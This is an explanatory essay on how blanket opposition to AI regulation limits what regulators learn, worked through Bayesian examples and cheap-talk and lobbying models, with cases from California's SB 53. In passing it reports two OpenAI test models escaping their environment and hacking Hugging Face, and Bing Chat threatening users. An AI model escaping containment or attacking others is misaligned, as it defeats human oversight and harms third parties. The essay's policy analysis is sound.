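# How Blanket Opposition to AI Regulation Affects What Regulators Learn

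## What regulators need to know about AI risk, and who tells them

Blanket opposition to AI regulation means opposing every proposed rule for AI systems, whatever it contains. The opponent may be a company or a trade association, which lobbies for a whole industry. An advocacy group that rejects every bill as too weak follows the same pattern. Regulators know less about AI systems than the companies that build them, so they depend in part on what interested parties say about each proposal. They learn nothing about a particular proposal from a party that gives the same answer to all of them.

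In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws for the most powerful AI models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so they are largely attempts to get information from developers. A state senator drafting such a bill and an agency official drafting a rule lack much the same knowledge, and "regulator" here refers to both.

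### Danger, cost and wording

A regulator weighing a rule needs to learn how dangerous the system is, what the rule would cost, and whether its text would work. A single objection often touches all three, but how much more developers know than regulators varies among them.

The gap between what developers and regulators know is widest on AI's dangers, because developers run the tests, see the failures before release and keep the training records. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, acknowledges in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that outsiders cannot see what happens inside AI labs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), says that labs rarely share pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training.

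Much of this secrecy has a commercial motive. In autumn 2026, the evaluation group METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain too. So developers know more about the danger than anyone else, but they don't necessarily know how large it is.

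A developer knows what a testing requirement would cost, including how many engineers it would tie up and how long it would delay a launch, while outsiders can only estimate this. Drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, Dickinson (2026) argues more generally in *Law Proofing the Future* that the knowledge needed for fine-grained rules is local, scattered and always changing, and that no legislature can gather it all. But each company knows only its own costs, and it has an obvious interest in reporting a high figure.

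The lead is mixed on the wording of a rule, and California's law on frontier models, SB 53, shows why. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself, though it did not have to. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

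The two companies then found different faults in the text. OpenAI had once opposed SB 53 but now wanted it to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish pointed to the law's reliance on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. McCandlish said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations, so a threshold at that level could miss capable models. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), adds that Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it backed SB 53 and had recommended 10^25 since June.

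Only Anthropic could have supplied that figure about its own models, and without it a legislator had little way of knowing how many of those models the threshold would cover. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to burden Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently, though it cannot see its rivals' data. But lawyers, enforcement officials and outside researchers can judge the drafting of a monitoring duty or a definition of "incident" about as well as a developer can, and sometimes better.

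### How the information arrives

The most formal channel in the United States is notice-and-comment rulemaking. A federal agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments from anyone, and must consider them before it issues the final rule. An agency can also put out a request for information (RFI), which asks for comments before there is a proposed rule or in place of one. In both cases, most agencies post the comments in a docket, a public online file. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) describe this procedure in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, for which they collected 40 such dockets on AI with 2,664 substantive comments.

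Public comments give agencies substantive information, at least across government as a whole. *DOCKET* (2026), a dataset that links 42.3 million comments to the rules they addressed, shows that about a third of the time, commenters offered specialized knowledge. When agencies rewrote a provision, they adopted commenters' wording in 11–26% of cases.

Legislatures receive views less formally. Companies, associations and campaign groups send letters to a committee or a governor saying they support a bill, oppose it, or would support it if it were amended in certain ways. Legislators have no general duty to answer the arguments in these letters, and often more people learn a group's position than its reasons.

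Private meetings leave the thinnest record. In early 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* None of the experts then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. In 13 of the 17 interviews, experts named advocacy, which includes private meetings and dinners, as an important route of industry influence. Wei and colleagues also note that many companies that back regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A regulator may therefore hear two positions from the same firm, only one of which outsiders can check. The researchers do not treat industry input as a problem in itself, and they consider some of it desirable because regulators need the expertise.

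These channels can also fail by carrying too much information. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, uses the term "information capture" for gaining control over a regulatory decision through the volume and complexity of the information supplied. The agency is legally required to consider everything it receives, but nothing requires senders to be brief, so letters, calls, memoranda and technical comments pile up. Groups with less money can't keep up and drop out, and the agency then hears mainly from those who can afford to stay. Wagner argues that this can happen even when nobody intends to manipulate the process, and even when officials are determined to resist.

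Information capture and blanket opposition are separate problems, though one sender can cause both, for instance by submitting 200-page comments that always end in "oppose". In AI policy, there is little evidence of overload so far. Only one of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mentioned it, and Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture.

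### What an objection is worth

Selective objection means opposing some proposals or provisions and accepting others based on what they contain. OpenAI's request on SB 53 fits this description because OpenAI named the gap and proposed a way to close it. As an example of blanket opposition, a congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI. This is one person's account, and more evidence is needed to establish how common such opposition is, but its effect on a listener is easier to determine.

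Suppose a regulator, before hearing from anyone, thinks a proposed rule has a 30% chance of being unworkable. A rule can be unworkable because it would fail at its purpose or because its costs would far outweigh its benefits. If a group then objects, how far the regulator should revise the estimate depends on how often that group objects to unworkable rules and how often it objects to workable ones.

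Take a selective objector that opposes 90% of unworkable rules and 10% of workable ones. Out of 100 proposals, 30 are unworkable and the group opposes 27 of them. It also opposes 7 of the 70 workable ones. That makes 34 objections, of which 27 are correct. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, is the same calculation in symbols:

$$P(\text{unworkable} \mid \text{objection}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.27}{0.34} \approx 0.79$$

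An objection from the group raises the estimated chance that a proposal is unworkable from 30% to about 79%. The group's silence is also useful. Only 3 of the 66 proposals it stays quiet on are unworkable, so its silence lowers the estimate to about 5%.

A group that opposes every rule objects to all 100 proposals, 30 of which are unworkable, so its objection leaves a regulator's estimate that a given rule is unworkable at 30%. A slightly more selective group, which opposes 100% of unworkable rules and 95% of workable ones, raises the estimate only to about 31%.

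| Objector | Opposes unworkable rules | Opposes workable rules | Estimate after an objection | Estimate after no objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 90% | 10% | about 79% | about 5% |
| Nearly blanket | 100% | 95% | about 31% | 0% |
| Blanket | 100% | 100% | 30% | never arises |

How much regulators learn from an objection depends on the ratio of the two rates, not on how strongly the objection is worded. That ratio is 9 for the selective objector and barely above 1 for the nearly blanket one. Regulators learn a lot when the nearly blanket group doesn't object, but that happens on fewer than 4 proposals in 100.

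If the regulator drops any rule that seems more likely than not to be unworkable, then with the selective objector's help it wrongly drops 7 workable rules and lets 3 unworkable ones through, making 10 mistakes in 100. An objection from either of the other two groups never raises the estimated chance that a rule is unworkable above 50%, so the regulator lets all 30 unworkable rules through.

For simplicity, the example takes the objector's rates as given and assumes the regulator knows them, whereas formal models of lobbying derive them from what the objector wants. It also counts only the objector's position, not the rest of its comment. A group that opposes everything may still submit test results or a drafting correction that the regulator can check, and these are useful whatever the group's record.

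### Unheeded warnings and withheld evidence

The blanket opponent in the example gave 30 true warnings, but a regulator who reasons correctly would have set them all aside because nothing distinguished them from the 70 false alarms. Suppose a developer with such a record knew that its strongest models fell below a proposed compute threshold, and said the threshold would not work. The point would be correct and important, but the regulator would take it for the usual objection. The company would lose too, because the regulator would also discount its objection to the rule that would do it the most damage.

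Blanket opposition also discourages companies from sharing evidence of danger. If an internal test shows a model doing something dangerous, a company that accepts some rules may want to publish the result because it supports a rule the company favours. A company that opposes all rules has an incentive to stay silent, since the result can only help the other side. Regulators have the fewest other sources for this kind of evidence, and because the company also opposes rules that require disclosure, the gap tends to perpetuate itself.

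Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) describe a related problem in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. If regulators must wait for strong evidence before they act, and companies hold that evidence, regulators may not get it by waiting. They cite disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which industries cast doubt on the risks and argued there was not yet enough evidence to act. Their AI example is Microsoft's Bing Chat, a web assistant that threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had gone wrong.

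It is hard to say how much of this silence comes from opposition to rules. Casper and colleagues attribute Microsoft's silence to public relations. Experts in nine of the interviews by Wei and colleagues said that industry gains influence by managing information, usually by withholding it, but competition alone explains a good deal of withholding. Anthropic supported SB 53 and still redacted most of METR's best evidence. Blanket opposition adds to the reasons a company already has for secrecy.

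### Sincere opposition

Someone who opposes every proposal may be sincere, because every proposal so far may have been bad for them. A company that expects each new rule to raise its costs is telling the truth when it says so each time. Opposition can also rest on principle. Dickinson argues that general law on fraud, contract and liability for harm already handles new technologies, and that legal change in response to them should be rare, modest and general. Someone who holds that view will honestly oppose almost any AI bill.

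An objection is insincere if the speaker does not believe it, and uninformative if the speaker would have raised it as readily against a good rule as against a bad one. An insincere objection can still be informative. For example, a company might claim that a rule is technically impossible when it merely finds the rule expensive, but if it makes that claim only about the most expensive rules, the regulator still learns something about cost. Someone who opposes all AI regulation on principle is sincere, but the regulator learns nothing from their objection about how this bill compares with the last one.

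A regulator can still learn something from a principled argument the first time it is made. If Dickinson's case is persuasive, the regulator has reason to start from a higher figure than 30% for every technology-specific rule. Repeating the case against each new bill does not help the regulator sort the bills, which requires comparing them. A sincere opponent could provide that comparison without giving up any principle, by saying which of ten bad bills are the worst and which clauses make them so.

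## Cheap-talk models: what a costless objection can convey

The earlier example treated each group's rate of objection as fixed, but a real company chooses what to say based on how it expects the regulator to react. Game theorists study this choice in models of cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing to send, bind nobody and cannot be checked. If a company writes that a rule would be ruinous but attaches no data, its letter is close to pure cheap talk. The regulator can still learn something from the letter, depending on what the company wants and what else it could have said.

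### One firm, one rule

The standard model comes from Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Suppose a proposed rule would impose a true burden θ, somewhere between 0 and 1. The firm knows θ, while the regulator knows only that every value is equally likely. The firm sends a message, and the regulator then picks a degree of leniency *a*, from enforcing the rule as drafted (0) to gutting it (1). The regulator wants leniency to match the burden, and the firm wants a fixed amount *b* more:

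$$\text{regulator's loss} = (a-\theta)^2, \qquad \text{firm's loss} = (a-\theta-b)^2$$

The gap *b* is the firm's bias, and both sides know how large it is.

If the regulator believed the firm's figures, a firm with a burden of 0.4 and a bias of 0.1 would report 0.5 and get exactly the leniency it wanted. A regulator who expected this would subtract 0.1, the firm would add another 0.1, and the figures would soon mean nothing. So there is no equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side can gain by changing alone) in which the firm reports its exact burden. Crawford and Sobel show that the firm can reveal only which of several ranges the burden falls in.

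Take the case of two ranges, "light" for burdens below a cutoff *t* and "heavy" for those above it. The regulator's best reply to each message is the midpoint of its range, *t*/2 or (1+*t*)/2. A firm whose burden is exactly *t* must be indifferent between the two, so the leniency it wants, *t* + *b*, has to lie halfway between them:

$$t+b=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t}{2}+\frac{1+t}{2}\right) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t=\frac{1}{2}-2b$$

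Firms with lighter burdens then prefer the lower reply and firms with heavier ones the higher reply, so none of them gains by lying.

At a bias of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3, and the regulator sets leniency at 0.15 or 0.65. The regulator's expected squared error is the sum of the cubed widths of the two ranges, divided by 12, which is (0.027 + 0.343)/12, or about 0.031. With no information, it would be 1/12, or about 0.083. A one-word message therefore reduces the expected error by more than 60%, even though the firm is biased and the regulator can't verify what it says.

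| Bias | Share of rules called heavy | Estimate after "heavy" | Estimate after "light" | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.021 |
| 0.1 | 70% | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 90% | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.061 |
| 0.24 | 98% | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.078 |
| 0.25 or more | 100% | 0.50 | never arises | 0.083 |

As the bias grows, the firm complains about more rules and each complaint moves the regulator less. At a bias of 1/4, the cutoff for complaining reaches zero and only an uninformative, or "babbling", equilibrium remains. Firms with light and heavy burdens then send the same message, which is called pooling. The model thus predicts blanket opposition from a firm whose interests are far enough from the regulator's.

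When the bias is smaller, there can be more than two ranges. Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Lecture 4* that each range is wider than the one below it by 4*b*. At a bias of 0.05 there can be three, with widths of about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53. Even a fairly candid firm is therefore vaguer about heavy burdens than about light ones.

The firm loses from its lack of credibility too. The regulator corrects for the firm's bias, so average leniency is 0.5 in every row of the table. Exaggeration therefore gets the firm no extra leniency overall, and more of the leniency goes to the wrong rules. The firm's expected loss equals the regulator's plus *b*², so both sides prefer the more informative equilibrium.

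A small bias makes informative talk possible but doesn't guarantee it. If the regulator doesn't read letters, the firm has no reason to make them informative, and the regulator then has no reason to read them. Crawford and Sobel argued informally that people would settle on the most informative equilibrium. Wolitzky describes later support from Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), who rule out any equilibrium in which the firm with the lightest burden would rather reveal that burden. At a bias of 0.1, such a firm wants leniency of 0.1 but would get 0.5 from a regulator who had learned nothing, so it would rather reveal its burden.

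That argument depends on the firm wanting some regulation when the burden is light, and many opponents don't. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) models a sender who wants the receiver to take the highest possible action, whatever the truth. In a single exchange about a single quantity, such a sender conveys nothing, because if two messages led to different degrees of leniency, it would always send the one that brought more leniency.

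### Ranking the provisions of a bill

*Comparative cheap talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2007) shows why a sender with no credibility on any single issue may still be credible when comparing issues, such as the many provisions of a bill.

Suppose two provisions have independent burdens, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Before hearing from the firm, the regulator estimates both at 1/2. If the firm says the first is heavier and the regulator believes it, the estimates move to 2/3 and 1/3, the average values of the larger and smaller of two such draws. The variance of each burden, given what the regulator knows, falls by a third, from 1/12 to 1/18.

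The firm has no reason to lie, because any claim that one provision is worse is also an admission that the other is milder. Suppose the first provision really is the heavier and the firm names the second. The two levels of leniency swap places, and with the quadratic losses above the firm's total loss rises by

$$\frac{2}{3}(\theta_1-\theta_2)$$

This expression does not contain the bias. However much extra leniency the firm wants, the firm and the regulator both want the most leniency where the burden is greatest.

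If a firm's bias is small, rating each provision separately conveys more than ranking two of them. The ranking conveys more once the bias passes about 0.19, and above 0.25 only the ranking conveys anything. Longer rankings convey more. With *N* provisions, the average squared error after a full ranking is 1/(6(*N*+1)), which is about 0.028 for five provisions and 0.015 for ten. Ranking five provisions conveys slightly more than a firm with a bias of just 0.1 could convey by rating each one.

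A letter that ranks a bill's five provisions from worst to mildest moves the regulator's estimates of their harm to 5/6, 4/6, 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. A letter that condemns all five leaves every estimate at 1/2. Chakraborty and Harbaugh treat the second letter as the coarsest possible ranking, with all five provisions in one category, which is equivalent to babbling.

A firm may prefer something in between. Suppose a legislator will delete any provision whose expected burden is above 0.6, and the firm gains more from deleting heavier ones. Adapting Chakraborty and Harbaugh's example of a professor recommending students, take a bill with three provisions:

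- If the firm condemns all three, each estimate stays at 0.5 and the legislator deletes nothing.
- If it ranks all three, the estimates are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and the legislator deletes one.
- If it names the worst two without saying which is worse, each of them has an expected burden of 0.625, and the legislator deletes both.

In a very long bill, the firm could get almost 80% of the provisions deleted by listing them as the worst, compared with 40% if it ranked every provision. If it lists more than 80%, the average burden of the listed provisions falls below 0.6 and the regulator deletes none of them. An opponent can therefore object to most of a bill and still be believed, as long as it leaves out the mildest fifth.

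A firm's ranking of provisions is credible only if both sides want more leniency where the burden is heavier, and if the provisions are similar enough in how much the firm cares about them and in what the regulator expects of them. In the quadratic model with a bias of 0.5, a ranking of two provisions is credible as long as the firm cares less than three times as much about one as about the other. With a bias of 1, the limit falls to five thirds.

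The regulator can relax the second condition if it knows the firm's priorities. In *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (2010), Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that a sender who wants the same outcome whatever the truth can always make some credible comparison. Suppose everyone knows that a firm minds an audit duty four times as much as a reporting duty. The regulator then raises its estimate only slightly when the firm complains about audits, but a good deal when it complains about reporting.

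Wolitzky doubts how robust this second result is. The sender is exactly indifferent between its messages, so any small private preference could determine which one it sends. The 2007 result is more robust when the firm's losses are quadratic, because lying then leaves the firm noticeably worse off unless the two burdens are nearly equal.

A ranking also omits any burden that all the provisions share, which a legislator badly needs to know about. If a definition covers too many companies, for example, it can make every provision more burdensome, but the ranking shows only how the provisions differ. A ranking therefore helps a committee that can amend a bill clause by clause much more than it helps a governor who can only sign or veto it.

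### Limiting the number of objections

A similar trade-off can work across many proposals if the regulator limits how many objections it will act on. *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (Jain, 2026) models a long series of exchanges in which the sender never sees what the receiver does. The receiver sets a quota for each message. Once the sender has used up that quota, the receiver treats further uses of the message as if the sender had sent a different one.

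In the earlier example, 30 of the 100 proposals are unworkable. If the regulator will act on only 30 objections, a firm that objects to everything uses up its quota on the first 30 proposals, of which about 9 are unworkable. If unworkable rules hurt the firm most, it does better to save its objections for those. Even a firm that dislikes all rules equally gains nothing by objecting to workable ones instead.

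Who benefits depends on the size of the quota. With a quota of 60, the firm could object to the 30 unworkable rules and to 30 workable ones. An objection would then be right half the time, just often enough for the regulator to accept it. The regulator would drop 30 workable rules, making as many mistakes as if it had ignored the firm and adopted all 100. Under Jain's result, such a firm can do as well as if it had publicly committed to a reporting policy, but the regulator does not always benefit.

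Quotas are also hard to enforce. The 31st objection may be correct, and a regulator who believes it will want to act on it. Jain's equilibrium concept does not require the regulator's response to be the best one after every history. Jain notes that Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos (2022) used a stricter concept that does, and found that repetition gives this kind of sender no advantage. A US agency could not formally cap objections in notice-and-comment rulemaking, since it must consider every comment, but a legislator could keep an informal count.

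A regulator can also set a quota on its own decisions and leave the number of objections unlimited. In *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (2023), Bergemann, Gan and Li study a decision-maker who commits in advance to how often it will take each action, whatever the evidence. Their example is a chief executive who tells every division to cut 10% of its staff and lets the managers' evaluations decide only who goes. A regulator could similarly announce that it will soften exactly three of a rule's ten provisions. The firm then can't get more provisions softened, so its remaining interest, which the regulator shares, is in getting the right three softened.

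Bergemann and colleagues prove that such a quota protects best against the worst case when the decision-maker knows neither the sender's bias nor what evidence the sender could produce. A decision-maker who instead takes the best action after each piece of evidence can lose the entire value of the information. The quota's drawback is that three may be the wrong number. In their model, the sender publicly commits to a way of gathering evidence, so the quota improves the choice of evidence but does not address lying.

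### Surprising recommendations and silence

Bias can make some messages more valuable. *The value of biased information* (Calvert, 1985) finds that it can make sense for a rational decision-maker using imperfect advice to seek out a biased adviser, even when the advice is no cheaper. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) explains that this is because an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser is a warning that no neutral adviser can give.

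Montanari and Nunnari (2024), in *Audi Alteram Partem*, model a source that reports the truth when it is informed and its favourite answer when it is not. A report that goes against the source's leaning must therefore be true, but one that agrees with it may not be worth acting on.

Suppose again that a regulator thinks a rule has a 70% chance of being workable and so plans to adopt it. An industry group objects to every unworkable rule and to some share of the workable ones. Its objection should change the regulator's decision only if that share is below 0.3/0.7, or about 43%. If it objects to half of the workable rules, the regulator does best to ignore its objections. The group's support would prove that a rule was workable, but the regulator would have adopted the rule anyway.

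Now suppose a safety group has an equal bias in the opposite direction, so it supports every workable rule and half of the unworkable ones. It opposes only unworkable rules, and its opposition prevents a mistake on 15 proposals in 100. A regulator inclined to regulate therefore learns more from the group that usually wants regulation, because only that group's opposition can change the regulator's decision. If the regulator is instead inclined against a rule, an unexpected endorsement from industry is what could change its decision.

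A more predictable adviser surprises the regulator less often. If the safety group supports 95% of unworkable rules, its opposition prevents only 1.5 mistakes in 100 proposals. If it supports all of them, it never surprises the regulator. Calvert's argument therefore favors advisers who have a known leaning but sometimes depart from it, and does not support blanket positions.

Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, build on Calvert and find a limit on how hostile a useful adviser can be. In their model, a policymaker leans towards a project whose net benefit is partly unknown. If the unknown part lies between −1 and 1 and the policymaker leans 0.2 in favour, advice against the project has no effect when it comes from an adviser who leans more than 0.6 against it. Just below that limit, the adviser's "yes" raises the estimate of the unknown part by 0.8,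 while its "no" lowers it by only 0.2. Past the limit, no answer changes the outcome, so the adviser can say anything and its "yes" need not reflect the facts. When the policymaker only wants information, the best adviser in this model shares the policymaker's leaning.

Silence from a habitual objector seems similarly surprising, but it is weaker evidence than an explicit statement of support. In the earlier example, silence from the group that objected to nearly every rule proved that a rule was workable. But if the group misses one proposal in ten because it is short of staff, its silence lowers the estimated chance that a rule is unworkable only from 30% to about 23%. A regulator who wants to learn from such a group should ask it directly whether it objects.

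### Several biased senders

Regulators usually hear from more than one side. In *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (2002), Battaglini proves that two biased experts can together reveal everything they know, even if their interests are very far from the decision-maker's. The result requires at least two issues to decide and experts who are biased in different directions.

Suppose a regulator must decide how much testing and disclosure to require of developers. A developer wants less testing than the regulator does but agrees with it about disclosure. A safety group wants more disclosure than the regulator does but agrees with it about testing. The regulator can use only the developer's report to set the disclosure rule and only the safety group's report to set the testing rule, so that neither has a reason to mislead it on the rule its report influences.

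Battaglini's 1999 working version motivates the model with the 1977 US House debate on the Clean Air Act, in which the car industry presented evidence on jobs and environmentalists presented evidence on health. Each side chose to speak about what it cared about most, whereas the regulator in the model relies on each side for the matter on which that side and the regulator agree. Another difficulty in applying the model to AI is that both experts must know the facts, and a safety group often cannot know how much testing an AI model needs.

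The result also depends on the range of possible policies. *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and Takahashi, 2008) gives the example of a fixed budget, with one analyst who favours education and another who favours the military. If their reports together call for more than the budget, the policymaker knows that something is wrong but not whose report to blame. Ambrus and Takahashi prove that when policies are bounded and the experts' biases are large and point in sufficiently different directions, the experts cannot reveal everything.

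If two developers both want leniency and both know the true burden, the regulator can act on the lower of their two reports, so that neither gains by exaggerating alone. But Battaglini shows that in one dimension no fully revealing equilibrium of this kind survives even a small chance of expert error. Under the lower-report rule, a developer loses nothing by exaggerating and can gain if the other mistakenly reports too high a figure, so both will exaggerate.

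*A model of expertise* (2001) shows that when experts speak one after the other, consulting a second expert with a bias in the same direction as the first never helps, while consulting one with the opposite bias always does. The model assumes that both experts have the same information. A regulator could therefore still learn more from ten AI companies' letters than from one if each company reported its own costs, but it would not learn more from ten signatures on one letter of general opposition than from one signature.

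These models also assume that each sender decides alone. If the two developers agree to inflate their reports, the lower figure is as misleading as the higher one. If a trade association writes for both, the regulator has no second report to compare. Opposed senders can collude too. In the testing and disclosure example, the developer could overstate the need for disclosure in return for the safety group understating the need for testing. If each shifts its report by half the other's bias, both halve their losses, and the regulator ends up with the wrong policy on both testing and disclosure.

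A regulator may also have to choose whom to consult. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) studies a leader who can consult a well-informed but biased adviser, a less informed but aligned one, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may first drop the aligned adviser, because this keeps the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader drops the informed adviser instead. For an AI regulator, that could mean relying on outside researchers who know less about a model than the company that built it.

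## Cost, verification and reputation as sources of credibility

With cheap talk alone, a firm that dislikes every rule has almost no way to be believed about any one of them. Its chances improve if objecting costs it something, if the regulator can check its claims, or if the two will deal with each other again. Each of these can make a false objection less attractive than a true one, though often by less than one would expect.

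### What spending on lobbying can show

Potters and van Winden worked out in 1992 when the cost of lobbying makes it informative. Potters, Sloof and van Winden (1997), in *Campaign expenditures, contributions and direct endorsements*, restate the result for election campaigns, and it carries over to rules. Suppose a regulator plans to adopt a rule, and a firm that wants it dropped in any case knows whether it is workable. Lobbying fully separates true objections from false ones only if

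$$\text{gain from a false objection} < \text{cost of lobbying} < \text{gain from a true objection}$$

Suppose a workable rule would cost a firm $20 million and an unworkable one $200 million. A $50 million campaign to stop the rule is worth its cost only if the rule is unworkable, so a regulator who sees the firm spend that much can believe its objection. A $1 million campaign is worth its cost either way. If the regulator dropped a rule whenever the firm spent $1 million, the firm would spend it every time, and the regulator couldn't tell from the spending which rules were unworkable. Ordinary lobbying fees are a tiny fraction of what a rich company could save by falsely objecting to an expensive rule.

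When the lobbying fee is too low to deter every sender with a false claim, the model predicts some bluffing. *Professionals and students in a lobbying experiment* (Potters and van Winden, 2000) gives a numerical version in which the listener initially believes the sender's claim has a one-in-three chance of being true. Persuading the listener is worth 2 to a sender with a false claim and 4 or 6 to one with a true claim. In equilibrium, senders with true claims always lobby and those with false claims do so a quarter of the time.

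The listener gives way just often enough to leave the false sender indifferent between lobbying and staying silent. That frequency equals the cost of lobbying divided by the false sender's gain if the listener gives way. With a gain of 2, the listener gives way a quarter of the time at a cost of 0.5, three quarters of the time at 1.5, and once in 200 times at 0.01. The wording of the message doesn't affect the frequency, because any text costs the same to send.

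The higher fee leads the listener to give the sender's message more weight, but the listener doesn't benefit. Potters and colleagues show that partial separation leaves the listener no better off on average than having no information, because the losses from being misled cancel out the gains from being informed.

The condition also requires the firm to gain more from blocking a rule when its objection is true than when it is false. That is plausible when "unworkable" means ruinously expensive. But a rule that is unworkable because it is ineffective costs a firm very little. The firm would then pay more to stop an audit that works than one that doesn't, so no level of spending could show that its objection is true. Spending also can't help an opponent on principle who minds all rules equally. That opponent gains the same from blocking any rule, so no amount is worth spending only when the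 objection is true.

Blanket opposition can be expensive and still uninformative. If the regulator already leans towards dropping a rule, there is an equilibrium in which the firm lobbies whatever the facts, because the regulator would take silence as an admission that the rule is fine. Potters and colleagues call such spending a pure social waste.

Campaign contributions can take the place of the fee. In Lohmann's 1995 model, groups whose interests match those of the policymaker's constituents are heard without contributing and report truthfully, while groups whose interests conflict with them must contribute money to make their reports credible. Dahm and Porteiro (2005), in *Informational Lobbying under the Shadow of Political Pressure*, class Lohmann's model among those in which a group cannot pass on information without paying for access. The contributions can be small compared with what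 the groups have at stake, because each report is one of several and shifts the decision only a little. A fee should therefore be compared with what that one report could gain, which may not be much for a minor participant.

Legislators can accept such contributions, but agency officials can't. Groll and O'Halloran (2025), in *Delegation and Lobbying*, note that few studies deal directly with lobbying in agency rulemaking. In their own model, industry lobbies at that stage by applying pressure, which weakens the rule and burdens the agency. If the burden is heavy enough relative to what the effort costs the industry, the agency proposes a rule so mild that nobody fights it. The industry's silence is then no evidence of whether a stricter rule would have been workable.

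### Paying to check a claim

Rasmusen (1993), in *Lobbying When the Decisionmaker Can Acquire Independent Information*, drops the assumption that a true claim is worth more to the lobbyist than a false one. The lobbyist has reason to be honest only because the politician might pay to check the claim. The politician chooses between the status quo and an innovation, but the labels are interchangeable, so here the default is to adopt a proposed rule. The default is right if the rule is workable, which has a prior probability of 0.6. The stake is 1, and a wrong decision costs the regulator the square of the stake, which is also 1. Lobbying costs the firm 0.3, and the firm gains 1 if the rule is dropped.

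If the firm objected only to unworkable rules, the regulator would stop checking and the firm would start to bluff. If the regulator checked everything, the firm would stop bluffing and the checks would be wasted effort. In equilibrium, both therefore act partly at random. The regulator must be indifferent between paying *c* for a check and trusting the firm, which costs the squared stake τ² whenever the objection is a bluff:

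$$\text{share of lobbying that is bluff} = \frac{c}{\tau^2}$$

The firm must be indifferent too. A bluff succeeds only if nobody checks it, and it has to succeed 30% of the time to cover its cost, so the regulator checks 70% of objections. In 100 proposals, the firm objects to all 40 unworkable rules and to some of the 60 workable ones:

| Cost of checking | Objections | Bluffs | Share of bluffs | Wrong decisions |
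|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 10 | 20% | 3 |
| 0.45 | 73 | 33 | 45% | 10 |
| Above 0.5 | 80 | 40 | 50% | 40 |

If a check costs more than 0.5, it costs more than it is worth. Rasmusen describes an equilibrium in which the regulator then never checks and accepts a random 30% of objections. It makes 40 mistakes, dropping 12 workable rules and adopting 28 unworkable ones. Rasmusen finds this equilibrium implausible, but a regulator that ignored the firm would also make 40 mistakes.

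Cheaper checking thus reduces bluffing even among the objections the regulator doesn't check. A higher lobbying fee doesn't change the share of bluffs here, because the firm gains as much from a false objection as from a true one, but it does lead the regulator to check less often. When the fee doubles to 0.6, the regulator checks only 40% of objections, and with checks costing 0.2, its mistakes double from 3 to 6.

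Rasmusen also finds that lobbying can leave the public worse off. The regulator could investigate rules on its own, which costs at least as much as checking an objection, and it would do so if the cost were below 0.4. Suppose investigating a rule costs 0.3 and checking an objection costs 0.2. Without lobbying, the regulator investigates all 100 rules and makes no mistakes. With lobbying, it checks only 35 objections and makes three mistakes. Its total cost, counting the mistakes, falls from 30 to 10, but the public gets three wrong decisions.

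If investigating costs more than 0.4, the regulator would have adopted all 100 rules without lobbying and been wrong about 40 of them, so lobbying helps the public. A legislator with no technical staff is closer to this case, while an AI agency with its own testing staff is closer to the case where investigating costs less than 0.4.

Blanket opposition would be a losing strategy against this regulator. If the firm objected to all 100 rules, 60% of its objections would be bluffs, and at a cost of 0.2 per check, the regulator would check every objection. The firm would have paid for 60 objections that had no chance of succeeding. But if an objection is just a one-page letter, the firm loses almost nothing by sending it, while the regulator still has to pay for the checks.

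### Penalties and the cost of lying

A penalty for false claims would make those 60 letters risky. Austen-Smith and Wright included such a penalty in a 1992 model where two opposing lobbyists can acquire information before trying to persuade a legislator. The legislator can check their claims, and a lobbyist caught lying is penalized. According to Rasmusen's summary, lobbying in this model helps the legislator and on average brings decisions closer to what voters want, though it sometimes leads to mistakes.

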